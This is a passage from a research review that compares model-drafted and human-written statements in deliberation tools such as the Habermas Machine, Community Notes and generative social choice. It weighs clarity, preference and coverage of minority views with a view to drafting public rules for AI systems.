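The person is equally likely to prefer statement A or B if their scores are equal, and has a 73 per cent chance of preferring A if it scores one point higher. The scores depend on the person's written opinion, so the same statement can score high for one member of a group and low for another. The model learned how opinions relate to preferences from other people, who took part in earlier sessions.

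This specialised training seems to have mattered more than size. *Habermas Machine* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model, predicted people's rankings better than chance without special training, but significantly worse than the small reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

### Which part mattered most

An ablation tests what a component contributes by removing it and measuring what changes. In tests with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, Tessler and colleagues compared four versions of the system: the full one, one without the simulated election, one without fine-tuning, and one without either. In their 2026 paper, they say that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed strongly.

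Bakker and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Fine-tuning raised participants' agreement by 0.40 on the scale of the study's statistical model, compared with a version of Chinchilla given only a few examples in its prompt. Choosing the best of 16 drafts added only another 0.12, though both gains were statistically significant. By 2024 the reward model had learned from more people, and from rankings instead of ratings, which may explain why selection became more useful.

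Results for individual groups varied a lot around these averages. *Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which participants chose among statements from all four versions. The full system's statement won the first vote. It leaned against compulsory voting and suggested that the government find other ways to raise turnout, which no participant had proposed. After the critiques, the winning statement came from the version with fine-tuning and no election, and it differed from the first winner only in minor details.

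If the simulated election matters most, the system's success depends heavily on the predicted votes, and organisers who adopt it would have to choose whose past rankings to train the reward model on.

### From UK policy to rules for an AI

Tessler and colleagues had Chinchilla generate 10,000 questions about British politics from 175 examples they had written, and kept about 5,500 after vetting. Most were yes-or-no questions about whether the country should do something. Before the first vote, the system has people's opinions for and against a single proposal, and must find a text that both sides can accept.

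Writing a constitution starts from an open question, and people may answer it by writing about different subjects without contradicting each other. To use the Habermas Machine, organisers would first have to divide that question into narrow ones with two sides. Whoever writes those questions would take over some of the participants' power to choose topics. At 15 minutes a question, a group would also need almost 19 hours to produce 75 texts, the number of principles in the public constitution.

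The Habermas Machine's statements averaged about 126 words in one experiment, and a single statement can contain a position, a reservation and a suggestion. A judging model that compares two answers under one principle at a time needs something shorter. Someone would have to divide each statement into principles after the vote, so the group would have approved the statement as a whole without voting on each principle.

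Each statement also represents only one small group. When 200 people took part in an online citizens' assembly using the system, every group discussed the same nine questions and received its own statements. A thousand people in groups of five would produce 200 statements on each question. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A hundred tables of ten people would each find a statement. The system would then look for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. This is still a proposal, and they warn that in very large groups, optimising for endorsement might lead to short, bland statements, and that people would find it hard to check whether a text based on a thousand opinions was faithful to those opinions.

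Bakker and colleagues found that their model still outperformed simpler versions on topics that had not appeared in its training, so the method may work on new subjects. But the system doesn't check facts or keep participants on topic, so organisers would still need moderators.

No research paper since the start of 2025 appears to report using the Habermas Machine to write rules for an AI system, although a company or public body could have tried it without publishing the results. The method in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a language model for a related task. The model takes short texts in which people say how an AI should behave and splits them into separate principles. It handles one person's text at a time, so it doesn't need to find a compromise, but it can still change what people asked for. In one example from the model's instructions, a person expects AI systems "to be honest and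 accurate", and the resulting principles require the AI to provide accurate and truthful information, avoid fabrication and acknowledge uncertainty. Acknowledging uncertainty is a reasonable reading of honesty, but the person hadn't asked for it.

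## Are model-written statements clearer and better liked than human-written ones?

In direct comparisons, people usually prefer a language model's text to a person's, though often by a small margin. Evidence on whether models write more clearly is mixed. None of these comparisons involved rules for an AI system, so they are only indirect evidence.

### The Habermas Machine against paid group members

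Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human writers in 75 six-person groups, with 439 participants in all. They picked one member of each group at random as a mediator to write group statements for the other five. The mediators received training and could earn bonuses of up to about half their base pay for statements that the group preferred. Each group discussed four questions, and for each one its members compared the mediator's statement with one from the Habermas Machine.

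Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. In a statistical model that accounts for repeated choices by the same people, the machine's statement had a 57.5 per cent chance of being preferred, give or take about four points. At that rate, a mediator would win about 1.7 of the four questions on average.

Members also rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and, regardless of their own view, how good its argument was. The odds of a higher agreement rating were 1.36 times as great for the machine's statements as for the mediators'. The machine's advantage was larger for argument quality, with an odds ratio of 1.54.

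Longer statements tend to do better with raters, and the machine's averaged 126 words against 105 for the human mediators'. Tessler and colleagues had changed their methods over several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings and the ratings of both agreement and quality. With length held constant, members still agreed more with the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues report this only for agreement, so length may explain part of the gap in rankings and quality ratings.

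Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the statements on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative (p = 0.001), and this was the strongest result. They also rated them less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Those three results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, so with nine qualities compared, one of them could easily be due to chance.

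The outside raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages in their article's one-page summary, but their detailed results don't support that.

### How even was the contest?

The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so nobody knows how the machine would do against an experienced mediator or a skilled drafter of rules. Each mediator in the study wrote one statement per question, whereas the machine wrote 16 drafts and submitted the one its reward model predicted would win. The 56 per cent therefore measures drafting and selection together. A mediator who could write several versions and test them on similar people might also have done better.

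The mediators also had no chance to revise their statements. The machine's revised statements beat its first ones by a wider margin than the machine beat the mediators, and the critiques still helped when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Critiques might have helped the mediators just as much.

The difference in speed is clearer. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues repeat their view that the system's main promise is quick, fair and scalable deliberation, not "superhuman" mediation.

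A group statement also differs from a candidate rule for an AI. The mediators and the machine had to reconcile five opinions on a policy question in one paragraph. Someone who proposes that "AI should be respectful" is writing a four-word rule and has no other opinions to reconcile. The machine's skill at combining views would matter less for a rule that short, though a model could still help a participant who struggles to put an idea into a sentence.

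Human-written statements in a public process are also harder to beat than those of a single mediator. When a thousand people submit proposals and vote on them, the winners are the best of several hundred texts, so a fair test would compare a model's statements with the best human ones, not with typical ones.

### Model statements against the best human opinions

Bakker and colleagues ran a small version of that comparison with the 2022 system. Each participant in a group of four wrote an opinion on a political question, and the model produced three statements from the four opinions. Each participant then rated the three statements and the other three members' anonymous opinions.

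On average, participants agreed more with the model's statements than with the human-written opinions 78 per cent of the time. When Bakker and colleagues compared only each person's favourite statement with their favourite opinion, participants agreed more with the statement 65 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.5 per cent on topics that had not appeared in the model's training.

The opinions were at a disadvantage because each person was explaining their own view, while the system chose statements for their appeal to the whole group. Even so, the best of three opinions did at least as well as the best of three model statements in about a third of cases, and in about two-fifths of cases on new topics. A participant-written slate gives people many more than three texts to choose from, which should raise the chance that one suits a given voter.

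Bakker and colleagues write that they don't know exactly why people preferred the model's statements. People also rated the statements highly for quality, so they may have responded to good writing as well as to a fair compromise. People may also call a text well written when they agree with it.

### Merging several human texts into one

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, has produced more evidence on this question than any consultation about AI. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, a test similar to Polis's group-aware consensus.

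Many notes never pass that test, sometimes because each contains only part of the useful information. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o-mini merge the notes on each post into one, writing 100 versions. A second model predicted how a simulated jury of raters would judge each version, and the system kept the one with the highest score. The Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts in a similar way.

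In one example, a post claimed that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One note objected that a president lacks the authority to do so. Another predicted that "He's not going to do it", and a third described a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. The merged note combined the point about authority with the plan for credit reports and left out the prediction.

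De and colleagues then showed 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, the merged note and the best existing note on each of 12 posts. Participants didn't know which was which. They found the merged note more helpful 75.2 per cent of the time, and 68.9 per cent of the time when they had rated both notes helpful. They also rated the merged notes higher for clarity, covering the key points, context, sources and avoiding an argumentative tone, with the largest gaps in context and sources.

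These win rates are higher than the Habermas Machine's, but the selection of posts favoured the merged notes. De and colleagues used only posts on which no existing note had yet won over the raters, and kept a post only if their own scoring model rated the merged note above the best existing one. The test shows that merging can help where human notes have fallen short and the system expects to improve on them, but not how often that happens.

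A follow-up with 20 participants tested the effect of selection separately from writing. Participants preferred the draft that the simulated jury picked over a random draft from the model 61.5 per cent of the time. Selecting good drafts was therefore a substantial part of the system's success, and organisers could apply the same kind of selection to texts that people write.

Merging facts is also easier than merging values. The system rejected any draft that expressed an opinion or speculated, which suits a fact-check. But rules for an AI are largely opinions about how it should behave, so the same filter would remove most of what participants had to say.

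### A field test with newer models

Since 2025, X has allowed programs as well as people to write Community Notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a program that used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the notes. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from ordinary raters. X labels such notes as written by AI, so raters could know that a program wrote them.

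When the same person rated both a model-written and a human-written note on a post, the two ratings were equal 71 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the person rated the model's note higher 54.4 per cent of the time.

The advantage varied with raters' politics. Li and Bakker scored each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Raters in the centre and on the left rated the model's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but raters on the right rated them only about 0.01 higher. This advantage would count for less under a rule such as group-aware consensus, which requires support in every group, than under a simple average.

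Raters can also attach tags that explain their ratings. The table gives the percentage of ratings with each tag, averaged over posts that had both kinds of note. Only raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful could choose the positive tags, and only those who found it less than fully helpful could choose the negative ones.

| Tag | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.9 | 64.9 |
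| Good sources | 58.2 | 51.2 |
| Unbiased language | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| Hard to understand | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4 | 22.3 |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| Note not needed | 36.6 | 25.7 |

Raters found the two kinds of note equally clear, and the small gap on "hard to understand" is not statistically significant. The model's notes were harder to read by one standard formula based on word and sentence length, which put them at about ten years of US schooling against a little over seven for the human notes. They were also longer, at 36 words against 27. Raters liked the model's notes for their sourcing and neutral tone.

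The 155 outside raters, by contrast, thought the Habermas Machine's statements were clearer. Length may explain the difference. A mediator who has to cover five people's views in about a hundred words can easily write something unclear, while most people can write a clear 27-word note on a single claim. Candidate rules for an AI are closer in length to the notes, so if length is the reason, a model would make short rules clearer only for participants whose own wording is poor.

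Good sourcing wouldn't help with rules for an AI either, because no reference work settles whether a chatbot should share political opinions. The model's advantage was greatest on health and conspiracy theories, where it could cite established authorities, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Raters also said more often that the model's note wasn't needed, frequently because the model had treated a joke or a personal opinion as a factual claim. A model drafting rules from participants' comments could misread a joke or an exaggeration in the same way.

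In the four comparisons, the models' margin was smaller when the human text was more comparable to theirs. The models won 75 per cent of the time against notes that had not yet persuaded raters, 65 per cent against opinions not written as compromises, 56 per cent against mediators with the same aim, and 54 per cent against human notes on the same posts. The studies also used different models, readers and subjects, which may have affected the margins too.

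Raw success rates on X are harder to interpret. In Li and Bakker's sample, 13 per cent of the model's notes and 18 per cent of the human notes earned the "helpful" status needed for public display. The model could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported an 86 per cent increase in helpful notes shown on X, while human notes often did well on fast-moving or delicate topics. The increase shows that the supply of helpful notes grew, but it doesn't show which text people prefer.

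In February 2026, X also began letting people improve a model's drafts. Its model, Grok, writes a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Later versions were more helpful than first drafts, which agrees with the Habermas Machine's results on critiques. However, a note's score often fell between versions before rising again.

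Only 1.8 per cent of notes written jointly by people and AI reached helpful status, against 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. This comparison may not reflect the quality of the joint notes, because they had a median of only five raters each, against 23 for the human ones, and tended to appear on posts that nobody else had written about.

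Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of the suggestions that criticised a note's sources but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement. That may be sensible in a fact-check. But in a process that sets rules for an AI, the organisers are asking for value judgements, and a drafting model that selected suggestions the same way would ignore the most important feedback.

### Does better wording make better training text?

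Clear wording could matter more in a principle for an AI than in an ordinary public statement, because a judging model applies the principle thousands of times during training. If the wording is ambiguous, the trained model learns the judging model's interpretation.

*Beyond Preferences* gives three reasons for having a model rephrase what people write. Many comments are too narrow, for example because they refer to one particular conversation. Others contain several ideas, and others are informal or idiomatic. The paper also proposes clarity as a criterion for judging a constitution, along with coherence and generality. All three criteria come from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out in *The Morality of Law* what rules must be like to work as law.

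Experiments on wording have focused on framing rather than clarity. In the experiment by Kyrychenko and colleagues, Llama-3-8B judged 1,800 conversations and matched people's choices 57.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The choice of principle made a moderate difference, with agreement ranging from 51.1 per cent for the worst principle to 62.5 per cent for the best.

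Positively framed principles did better than negatively framed ones in this test, with an odds ratio of 1.27. That is a difference of about six percentage points at the average match rate. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it as 27 per cent more likely, which treats odds as probabilities. Principles about a general trait, such as being reliable, did slightly worse than principles about a specific behaviour, with an odds ratio of 0.95, a difference of a little over one percentage point. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI rewrote many winning statements in the trait form, as in "Choose the response that is most respectful".

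These numbers don't isolate the effect of wording, because Kyrychenko and colleagues sorted existing principles into positive and negative ones and compared the two sets instead of writing each principle both ways. A negative principle about medical advice and a positive one about human rights differ in subject as well as framing, and the subject may account for some of the gap.

The same problem affects their finding that trained models follow negative principles better. A model trained on Anthropic's constitution beat an untrained version 63 per cent of the time on a principle against aggression, but only 23 per cent of the time, the lowest score of all, on a principle about ethical sensitivity that was also negatively framed. How concrete a principle is may matter more than whether it says "most" or "least". Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models do best with clear rules about actions.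 They also cite Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour.

A shorter constitution may work as well as a long one. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a statistical method to pick 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles, avoiding overlap. The model trained on these 15 resisted attempts to get round its safety training better than the model trained on all 58 (0.679 against 0.580, where higher is better), but did slightly worse on requests for harmful help (0.688 against 0.700). Removing repetition, which a language model can do quickly, may therefore help more than polishing each sentence.

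None of these experiments trained one model on an unclear principle and another on a clear rewrite with the same meaning. The clearer version would probably work better, but nobody has measured by how much. If participants' rough wording already produces nearly the same behaviour, clearer statements drafted by a model would mainly help the people who vote on them.

### Has the same public judged both kinds of slate?

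No published experiment appears to have asked the same people whether they prefer a set of rules for an AI written by participants or one drafted by a model. A little-known test of this kind may exist, but neither Collective Constitutional AI nor the Habermas Machine experiments included one.

*Beyond Preferences*, the closest study in subject, asked people to compare two constitutions for AI. A language model drafted both, one from people's written reasons and their statements about how AI should behave, and the other from principles inferred only from people's choices between pairs of answers. Participants strongly preferred the first, both for themselves and as a standard for AI in general, and judged it more coherent and more open to different values. The study did not include a human-written constitution, but it does suggest that the quality of a model's draft depends on how much people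 have told it in their own words.

Community Notes comes closest in design. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argued for pooling notes written by people and by models, and letting only people decide which are helpful. X now largely works this way, and Li and Bakker could compare human-written and model-written notes because the same raters judged both. A public process on AI rules could likewise put participant-written and model-drafted statements on one ballot, without telling voters who wrote which.

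## Which method leaves out fewer of the participants' views?

People can vote only for statements on the slate, so a rule that nobody drafts cannot win. Suppose five people must choose one rule for how a chatbot handles political opinions. Under R1, the chatbot declines to give any. Under R2, it gives a frank opinion when asked. Under R3, it gives an opinion when asked and adds the best case against it.

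| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | R1 | R3 | R2 |
| Two | R2 | R3 | R1 |
| One | R3 | R1 | R2 |

R3 beats R1 by 3 to 2, because the two people who want frank opinions and the person in the last row prefer it. It also beats R2 by 3 to 2. If nobody drafts R3, R1 beats R2 by 3 to 2. Three of the five would rather have had R3, but that preference doesn't appear in the count. The Schulze method's independence of clones doesn't help with a missing statement, because it only protects a vote against duplicates.

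An omission would have had a different effect in Collective Constitutional AI, where people voted on each statement separately. The constitution would have lacked the missing idea, and a less popular one would have taken its place, because the organisers went down the ranking until they had 95 ideas.

Participants seem better at putting unexpected views on a slate, and a model may be better at writing compromises like R3. No published experiment appears to have produced both a participant-written and a model-written slate from the same group and counted the views missing from each, so the evidence on coverage is indirect.

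### The power to choose what people vote on

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much an official can gain from being the only person who may make proposals. Suppose a town votes on its school budget, and spending falls back to £20 million if the town rejects the official's proposal. The voter in the middle wants £50 million and dislikes a budget more the further it is from that figure. That voter will accept anything up to £80 million, which is as far from £50 million as £20 million is. An official who wants a large budget can propose slightly less than £80 million and win, although a majority would have preferred £50 million. With a fallback of £40 million, the official could get no more than £60 million.

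A public process on AI rules also has a fallback, either the developer's own rule or no rule at all. The less participants like the fallback, the more readily they will approve a statement that is some way from what they want.

When options differ in more than one respect, there is usually no option that beats every other by a majority. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that somebody who controls the order of a series of majority votes can then lead a group from almost any option to almost any other. Suppose there are three drafts, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An organiser who wants A to win holds the vote between B and C first. B wins, and then A beats B. An organiser who wants C to win starts with A against B. A wins, and then C beats A.

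McKelvey's organiser has to know what everyone prefers, and few human organisers do. The Habermas Machine comes closer to knowing this because it predicts how each person would rank every draft before it selects the ones to show. Its designers use the predictions to find a text the group will like, but someone else who controlled the system could use them to pick a slate on which their preferred text would win.

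Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example of missing options. As they describe it, voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, but nothing in between, even if an intermediate arrangement would have had much more support. Fish and colleagues argue that a language model could write the missing options after reading what people think.

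### Slates that participants write

Research on wiki surveys supports letting participants add candidate statements. In this method, which Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy developed, respondents repeatedly choose between two items. They can also add their own items, which later respondents vote on. Organisers start the list with a few items, as they do on Polis. Salganik and Levy published two case studies in 2015, one on New York City's sustainability plan. In both, respondents had contributed most of the ten best-scoring ideas.

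They attribute this to the number and variety of respondents' ideas. Some of the least popular ideas also came from respondents, but a long and uneven list usually contains a few very popular ones that the organisers had not thought of. Collective Constitutional AI fits this pattern, since most of the winning principles did not come from the organisers' seed statements. Both results are about popular ideas, so they don't show that open submission also picks up views that few people hold.

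A slate written by participants can miss a view when the people who hold it don't write. In the example of the five people, the four who prefer R1 or R2 would probably propose their favourites, so R3 reaches the slate only if the fifth person submits it. Many people stay silent when writing is optional. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of online groups of about four people solving a logic puzzle, and about one in five participants never posted a message. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem because everybody writes an opinion before anyone sees a draft, though the drafting may still leave some opinions out.

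Open submission also produces duplicates and more statements than anyone will read. The average participant in Collective Constitutional AI voted on 34 of the 275 statements, or about 12 per cent. A view can therefore be on the slate without most participants seeing it. If three statements expressed a participant's view and Polis had picked statements with equal odds, that participant would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of them.

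This affects small groups most. Suppose that 30 of the 1,002 participants shared an unusual view and one of them wrote a statement that expressed it well. On average, only about four of the 30 would have voted on the statement, along with about 120 people who didn't share the view. Polis would also have had trouble identifying the 30 as a group, because two participants who each voted on 34 statements would have had only about four statements in common, and Polis fills in missing votes with averages.

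A language model could fill some of these blanks without writing any statements. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), describes an experiment with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs from a set of 67 policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on part of these choices and had them predict the rest.

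The models predicted voters' preferences better than a rule that assumed everyone would side with the candidate closest to their own political orientation. Combining a sample of voters with the models' predictions also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. But the models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and the policies were ready-made. Organisers would have to test the method again on statements as uneven as those participants write.

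### Drafting for every large enough group

The Habermas Machine looks for one text that a whole group can accept. Fish and colleagues want a slate of texts that may contradict each other, each representing part of the public. They call their approach generative social choice, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. They first prove what their process would achieve with a perfect language model, then test how close a real model comes.

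The perfect model answers two kinds of query. A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns the person's utility, meaning how well the statement captures their view. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r and returns the statement, out of all possible statements, that maximises the utility of the r-th most satisfied member. If r is 1, the statement only has to suit one person perfectly. If r is the size of the group, the query maximises the utility of the least satisfied member, which Fish and colleagues liken to finding a lowest common denominator.

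In the five-person example, if a first choice counts as 3, a second as 2 and a third as 1, the least satisfied person gets 1 from R1, 1 from R2 and 2 from R3. If these were the only possible statements, a generative query with r set to 5 would return R3, whether or not anyone had proposed it.

To draft five statements for 100 people, the process runs as follows:

1. It requests the statement that gives the 20th most satisfied person the highest utility.
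2. It finds the 20 people who like this statement most, matches them to it, and removes them from the pool.
3. It repeats both steps with the people who remain until it has matched everyone.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate has a property they call balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements, u_i(α) person i's utility for statement α, and ω(i) the statement matched to person i. Each statement is matched to an equal share of the people, give or take one. The slate has the property if there is no group S, statement α and threshold θ for which all three of these conditions hold:

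- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every person i in S
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S

With 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20. If 20 people would all rate the same statement at least 5 out of 7, the slate must give at least one of them a statement that they rate 5 or higher.

This follows from what happens when the process first removes a member of any such group of 20. Until then all 20 were in the pool, so the model could have returned the statement that they all rate at 5 or more. It returned the statement with the highest utility for the 20th person, so everyone matched to that statement, including the removed member, must rate it at least 5.

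This guarantee protects only one member of each group of 20. However many people share a view, up to 19 of them may get a worse statement than they could have had. If only 19 people hold a view, the slate may leave it out. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger rule, under which no group of 20 could all gain by moving to another statement, but showed that sometimes no slate satisfies it.

A longer slate therefore protects smaller minorities. With 1,002 participants and five statements, a group needs 201 members to have a claim to representation. With 75 statements, the number of principles in the public constitution, it needs 14, and with 275 it needs only four. On Polis, a single person can put a statement on the slate if the moderators accept it. Open submission therefore works better for very small groups, but a model's slate could protect larger groups whose members never write anything.

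The guarantee is also difficult to apply to a constitution. Fish and colleagues treat each statement as a person's whole view of a topic, so one good statement is enough to represent someone. But a rule for an AI covers only part of a person's view. Someone may care about privacy, political balance and accessibility, and the guarantee gives them a claim to only one statement. Fish and colleagues considered letting people spread their claims over several statements, but expected this to produce vague, inoffensive ones. Organisers might run the process separately for each subject, though somebody would then have to choose the subjects.

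### What happened with real models

Fish and colleagues tested their process on abortion policy. They used a language model to turn written opinions from 100 US residents into five statements. They then surveyed 100 other residents and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of these 100, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by their statement, and only one chose a rating below "well," the midpoint of the scale.

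The new sample made this a demanding test, because the model had been given nothing written by the people who judged its statements. The result doesn't show whether the best five statements written by participants would have done worse. The test also covered a much-discussed topic. Most Americans already have a position on it, and the model was trained on a great deal of text about it.

A question about AI may be harder, and the approach has been tried on one only once. In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) describe a pilot with hundreds of participants on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The pilot also produced five statements, which they say faithfully represented US opinion. It seems to have been part of an earlier version of the original study.

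In the sequel, Boehmer and colleagues consider what happens when the model makes mistakes. They allow the discriminative query to be wrong by a fixed amount. The generative query may find a statement with too few supporters, overestimate how much people like it, or search only among statements below its length limit. They added the last error after noticing that GPT-4o often wrote less than its word limit allowed.

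The guarantee then weakens gradually as the errors grow. A group may need to be larger to have a claim, and the statement it missed may need to be better by a wider margin than the one it got. For example, if errors raised the required size by half, a group of 100 people with five equal statements would need 30 members to have a claim instead of 20. This is more realistic than a guarantee that assumes a perfect model, but organisers would still have to measure the errors to know how much protection remains.

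Boehmer and colleagues also limit the total number of words in the slate instead of the number of statements, so a group with a tenth of the people is entitled to a tenth of the words. In their example, nine people share an opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would suggest to a reader that opinion was evenly split, so their rule gives the majority nine-tenths of the space.

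That makes sense for a summary of public opinion, but less so for a ballot, because the vote will show how many people support each statement. On a ballot, the one dissenter needs a clear statement to vote for, and the nine need only one or two.

Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to build PROSE, a working version of the method that needs only people's free text and a target length. They tested it on four sets of texts from drug reviews and a Polis discussion about improving a city. It did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality. However, a model estimated how satisfied people would be, so the comparison depends on the same kind of prediction that PROSE uses to write the slate.

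In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) objects to that reliance on prediction, arguing that models are weak at capturing the structure of people's preferences on contested topics, where generative social choice would be most valuable. As part of the evidence, Flechtner cites a study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave 54 models the survey that people had filled in after taking part in citizens' assemblies. The score measures how consistently the reasons that respondents accept match the policies they prefer. People averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, although 31 of the 54 models did about as well as people.

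Those models answered a survey without being given any particular person's opinions. Predicting how someone will rate a statement based on their written opinion is a different and probably easier task, and Fish and colleagues report that their model did it accurately. Flechtner's objection is stronger for people who wrote little or wrote unclearly, because the model then has to rely on general assumptions about people.

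### How much of the minority reaches the Habermas Machine's statements

The Habermas Machine blocked only exact repeats among its drafts, so the slate could still lack variety. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that people might feel poorly represented by such a slate even if the system counted their votes fairly. They suggest that the drafts as a set should reflect majority and minority opinions in proportion, though individual drafts could lean towards one side or try a different compromise.

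For the original study, Tessler and colleagues measured how much the minority influenced the group statements. They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding (here, 768 numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they encoded two short texts, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes." and its opposite. They used the line between the two embeddings as a scale from disagreement to agreement and placed every opinion and group statement on it.

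Ninety-six per cent of the group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in their group. To find out how much each side counted, Tessler and colleagues modelled a statement's position as a weighted average:

position of statement = (1 − w) × majority position + w × minority position

The minority averaged 29 per cent of the group. Its weight w was 0.29 in the first statements, exactly proportional to its size, and 0.36 after the group had written critiques. The first statements seem to have leaned towards the majority, and the minority's critiques then moved the revised ones towards the minority. If the majority's average position is 0.8 and the minority's is −0.6, a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 0.39, and a weight of 0.36 at about 0.30.

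An embedding score of this kind can detect whether a statement leans too far to one side of a yes-or-no question, but not whether it contains the minority's reasons, conditions or alternatives, because the score uses only one direction in a 768-dimensional space. A statement that the group was "on balance somewhat in favour" could score 0.39 without mentioning any argument from either side. A proposal such as R3, which accepts part of both positions, would score somewhere in the middle, as would every vague compromise.

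The scale is also imprecise. Its correlation with participants' own ratings of their positions was 0.64, so it accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas that a blend of the original opinions would not contain. The 155 outside raters found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether they included the minority's view.

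A short statement has to leave out some of what participants wrote. Five opinions of 65 words total 325 words, and the Habermas Machine's statements averaged about 126 words in one experiment. A thousand such opinions would total 65,000 words, so a statement of the same length would have about one word for every 500 words of opinion. To help people check texts based on so many opinions, Tessler and colleagues point to research by Saunders and colleagues (2022), in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. The same technique might help participants notice a missing view.

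Another approach is to look for the statement that leaves the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. In 2025 Carter Blair and Kate Larson proposed pursuing this aim while the statement is being written. Their method extends several partial statements a little at a time, predicts how well each one suits each participant, and continues with those predicted to best satisfy their least satisfied participant. In their tests, the least satisfied participant scored higher than with the Habermas Machine, but models supplied the scores. The method stops a statement from ignoring one participant completely, but it may also favour text that offends nobody because it says little, which is the risk with Fish and colleagues' lowest common denominator.

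### Model-built party statements against official ones

Gudiño-Rosero compared model-written texts with texts published by six Swiss political parties on twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. For each of 138 members of parliament, Gudiño-Rosero built an agent, a language model that answered on the member's behalf based on their speeches and votes between 2003 and 2023. Another model, the mediator, drafted four short statements from the agents' positions. Over five rounds, the agents rated and criticised the statements and the mediator revised them.

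Gudiño-Rosero measured coverage by dividing each party into factions based on how its members had voted, using a method adapted from Polis. A text covered a faction if the faction's agents rated it at least 3.75 out of 5 on average for representing their view. Factions counted equally regardless of size. The same agents then rated the party's press release on the proposal.

| Party | Proposals on which the model's statements covered more factions | Proposals compared |
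|---|---|---|
| The Centre | 9 | 10 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 | 10 |
| Social Democrats | 10 | 12 |
| Greens | 9 | 12 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 | 11 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 | 7 |

The table counts only differences that were statistically reliable. Overall, the model's statements did better in 47 of 62 comparisons, even though they were limited to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and the press releases had no length limit.

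The contest gave the model an important advantage because the mediator received five rounds of feedback from the agents who later judged its work, while the press officers received none. Gudiño-Rosero notes that press releases also have other purposes, including persuading voters and making the party look united. A party may leave out its internal disagreements deliberately.

The agents also represented some politicians better than others. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same politicians' speeches about the proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, but only 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The Centre's nine wins out of ten therefore depend on agents that represented its politicians poorly. When the speeches replaced the agents' records as the basis for judging, the Centre still won 6 of 7,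 but the FDP fell to 3 of 7.

In one example, the Centre opposed an initiative to create a national climate fund. Its press release and the model's statement both objected to the cost, the possible taxes and the overlap with existing spending. The press release also mentioned the government's existing spending on biodiversity, while the model's statement instead raised pressure on the cantons and the risk of too much centralisation. A slate containing both texts would have covered more than either alone.

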